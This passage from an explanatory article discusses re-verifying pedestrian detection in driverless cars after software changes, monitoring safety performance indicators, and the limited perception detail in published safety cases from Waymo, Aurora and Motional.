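| The test counts frames as independent | The margin of error is tiny, and the report does not give the number of people |
| The limit changed between requirement and test | The two documents give different numbers, as with SMIRK's five-frame rule |
| The developers tuned the detector on the verification data | Results improve with each release on the old data but not on new recordings |

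### After a change

A safety case describes one version of the software, but developers update their software often. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company repeats its readiness analysis before safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle platforms. The type of change determines how much evidence the developer of the example car has to redo.

| Change | Evidence to redo | Evidence that can stay |
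|---|---|---|
| Retrained or compressed detector | Certificates, recall, lengths of gaps in detection, false tracks, closed-loop simulations | Pedestrian counts, rain measurements, brake tests |
| New LiDAR or mounting position | All of the above, plus the recordings and rain measurements | Pedestrian counts, brake tests |
| New score threshold | Recall, gap lengths, false tracks, closed-loop simulations | Rain measurements, brake tests |
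| New tracker | Confirmation tests, false tracks, closed-loop simulations | Certificates and recall for single frames |
| New town | Pedestrian counts, mix of people and weather, recall on local recordings | Individual certificates, brake tests |

A developer can store the lowest score that each certificate guarantees instead of just "passed". If the threshold changes, the developer can then compare the stored scores with the new value instead of rerunning the proofs. If the tracker changes, the certificates stay valid, but the new tracker may need more accurate boxes than they guarantee.

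The same verification recordings can be used to test several versions of the detector, but not indefinitely. Each time engineers study the failures and adjust the training, the next version fits those particular recordings better. The developer should therefore reserve some unexamined encounters for each major release.

The town may change even if the software stays the same, so each assumption in the argument needs one of the safety performance indicators that UL 4600 calls for.

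- Rain: the share of wet encounters in which a pedestrian loses more than a fifth of the expected returns. If the car records 12 such cases in 100, the assumed limit of 5% is almost certainly wrong.
- Exposure: the number of pedestrians who stay in the car's path. More than one per ten hours, over a long enough period, breaks the crash budget even if the detector is unchanged.
- Confirmation: the distance at which the tracker confirms each pedestrian, with an alert for anyone visible from 45 m and confirmed inside 35 m.
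- Persistence: the lengths of gaps in confirmed tracks, compared with those in the closed-loop simulations.
- Braking: the deceleration that the car achieves on wet roads, compared with the assumed 4 m/s².
- False tracks: hard braking with nobody within 2 m, compared with the limit of one per 100 hours.

Aurora gives hard braking as an example of such an indicator. A single hard brake may be the right response to a surprise, but a rising rate calls for an investigation.

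The car can't count pedestrians it never detected, so these measurements need a second source. The developer could have people label a random sample of recordings, or run a larger, slower detector on them afterwards. But the larger detector may miss the same pedestrians as the one in the car, particularly if both were trained on the same data, so some human labelling is still necessary.

Crashes accumulate too slowly to serve as a warning. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, takes almost three years to cover a million hours. If the true crash rate were ten times the budget of one per million hours, the fleet would average one crash every 100 days, and the first could be fatal.

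### What developers publish

Published descriptions of real safety cases contain little of this detail about perception. The most informative account of how a company decides to release its software comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) presents twelve criteria that Waymo applies to a proposed release. Several concern the whole vehicle's behaviour. One compares its predicted collision rate per million miles with that of human drivers, at each level of severity. Another compares its ability to avoid collisions with that of a chosen benchmark, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. A separate criterion covers pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. None of these requires a perception certificate or sets a minimum recall, and the paper deliberately omits numerical targets.

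Favarò and colleagues also argue that nobody can yet add up the risks from all sources of harm into a single number. They combine quantitative results with expert judgement instead. Their objection is reasonable against any developer who claims to have calculated the top claim, G1, but it is weaker against G2, which concerns one hazard whose encounters can be counted.

Aurora's report describes perception tests in more detail. When a truck encounters debris, for example, specialists label the object's type and speed in the recording, and engineers then check whether new software versions recognise it. The report says the company's long-range LiDAR can detect and track objects more than 450 m away. Its description of perception testing gives no detection rates by range and mentions no certificates. According to Aurora's *Guiding the Industry*, the company used its safety case framework to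 validate the decision to start driverless operation.

In its *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026), Motional, another developer of driverless cars, lists road tests, track tests, simulation, and verification and validation of safety-critical systems as the evidence behind its driverless milestones. Verification and validation could include formal proofs, but the company does not mention them there.

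These documents are public summaries, so a company may use certificates internally without saying so, but readers have no basis for assuming that it does. Without recall by range, readers also can't check whether the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the vehicle to stop.

Independent audits could fill some of this gap, depending on what the auditors examine. Waymo (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD audited its process for managing its safety case, from writing claims to identifying evidence, and found that it met an industry best practice and an international standard. The announcement contains no perception results. In early 2026 the safety firm Edge Case reviewed the structure and claims of Aurora's safety case, according to an Aurora press release carried by KBEW 98 Country. Torc, a developer of driverless trucks, says that its outside assessor also reviews the quality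 and adequacy of the evidence for each claim. Auditors who review evidence this way could establish whether a certificate belongs to the detector in the vehicle, but they might never see the certificate if they audited only procedures.
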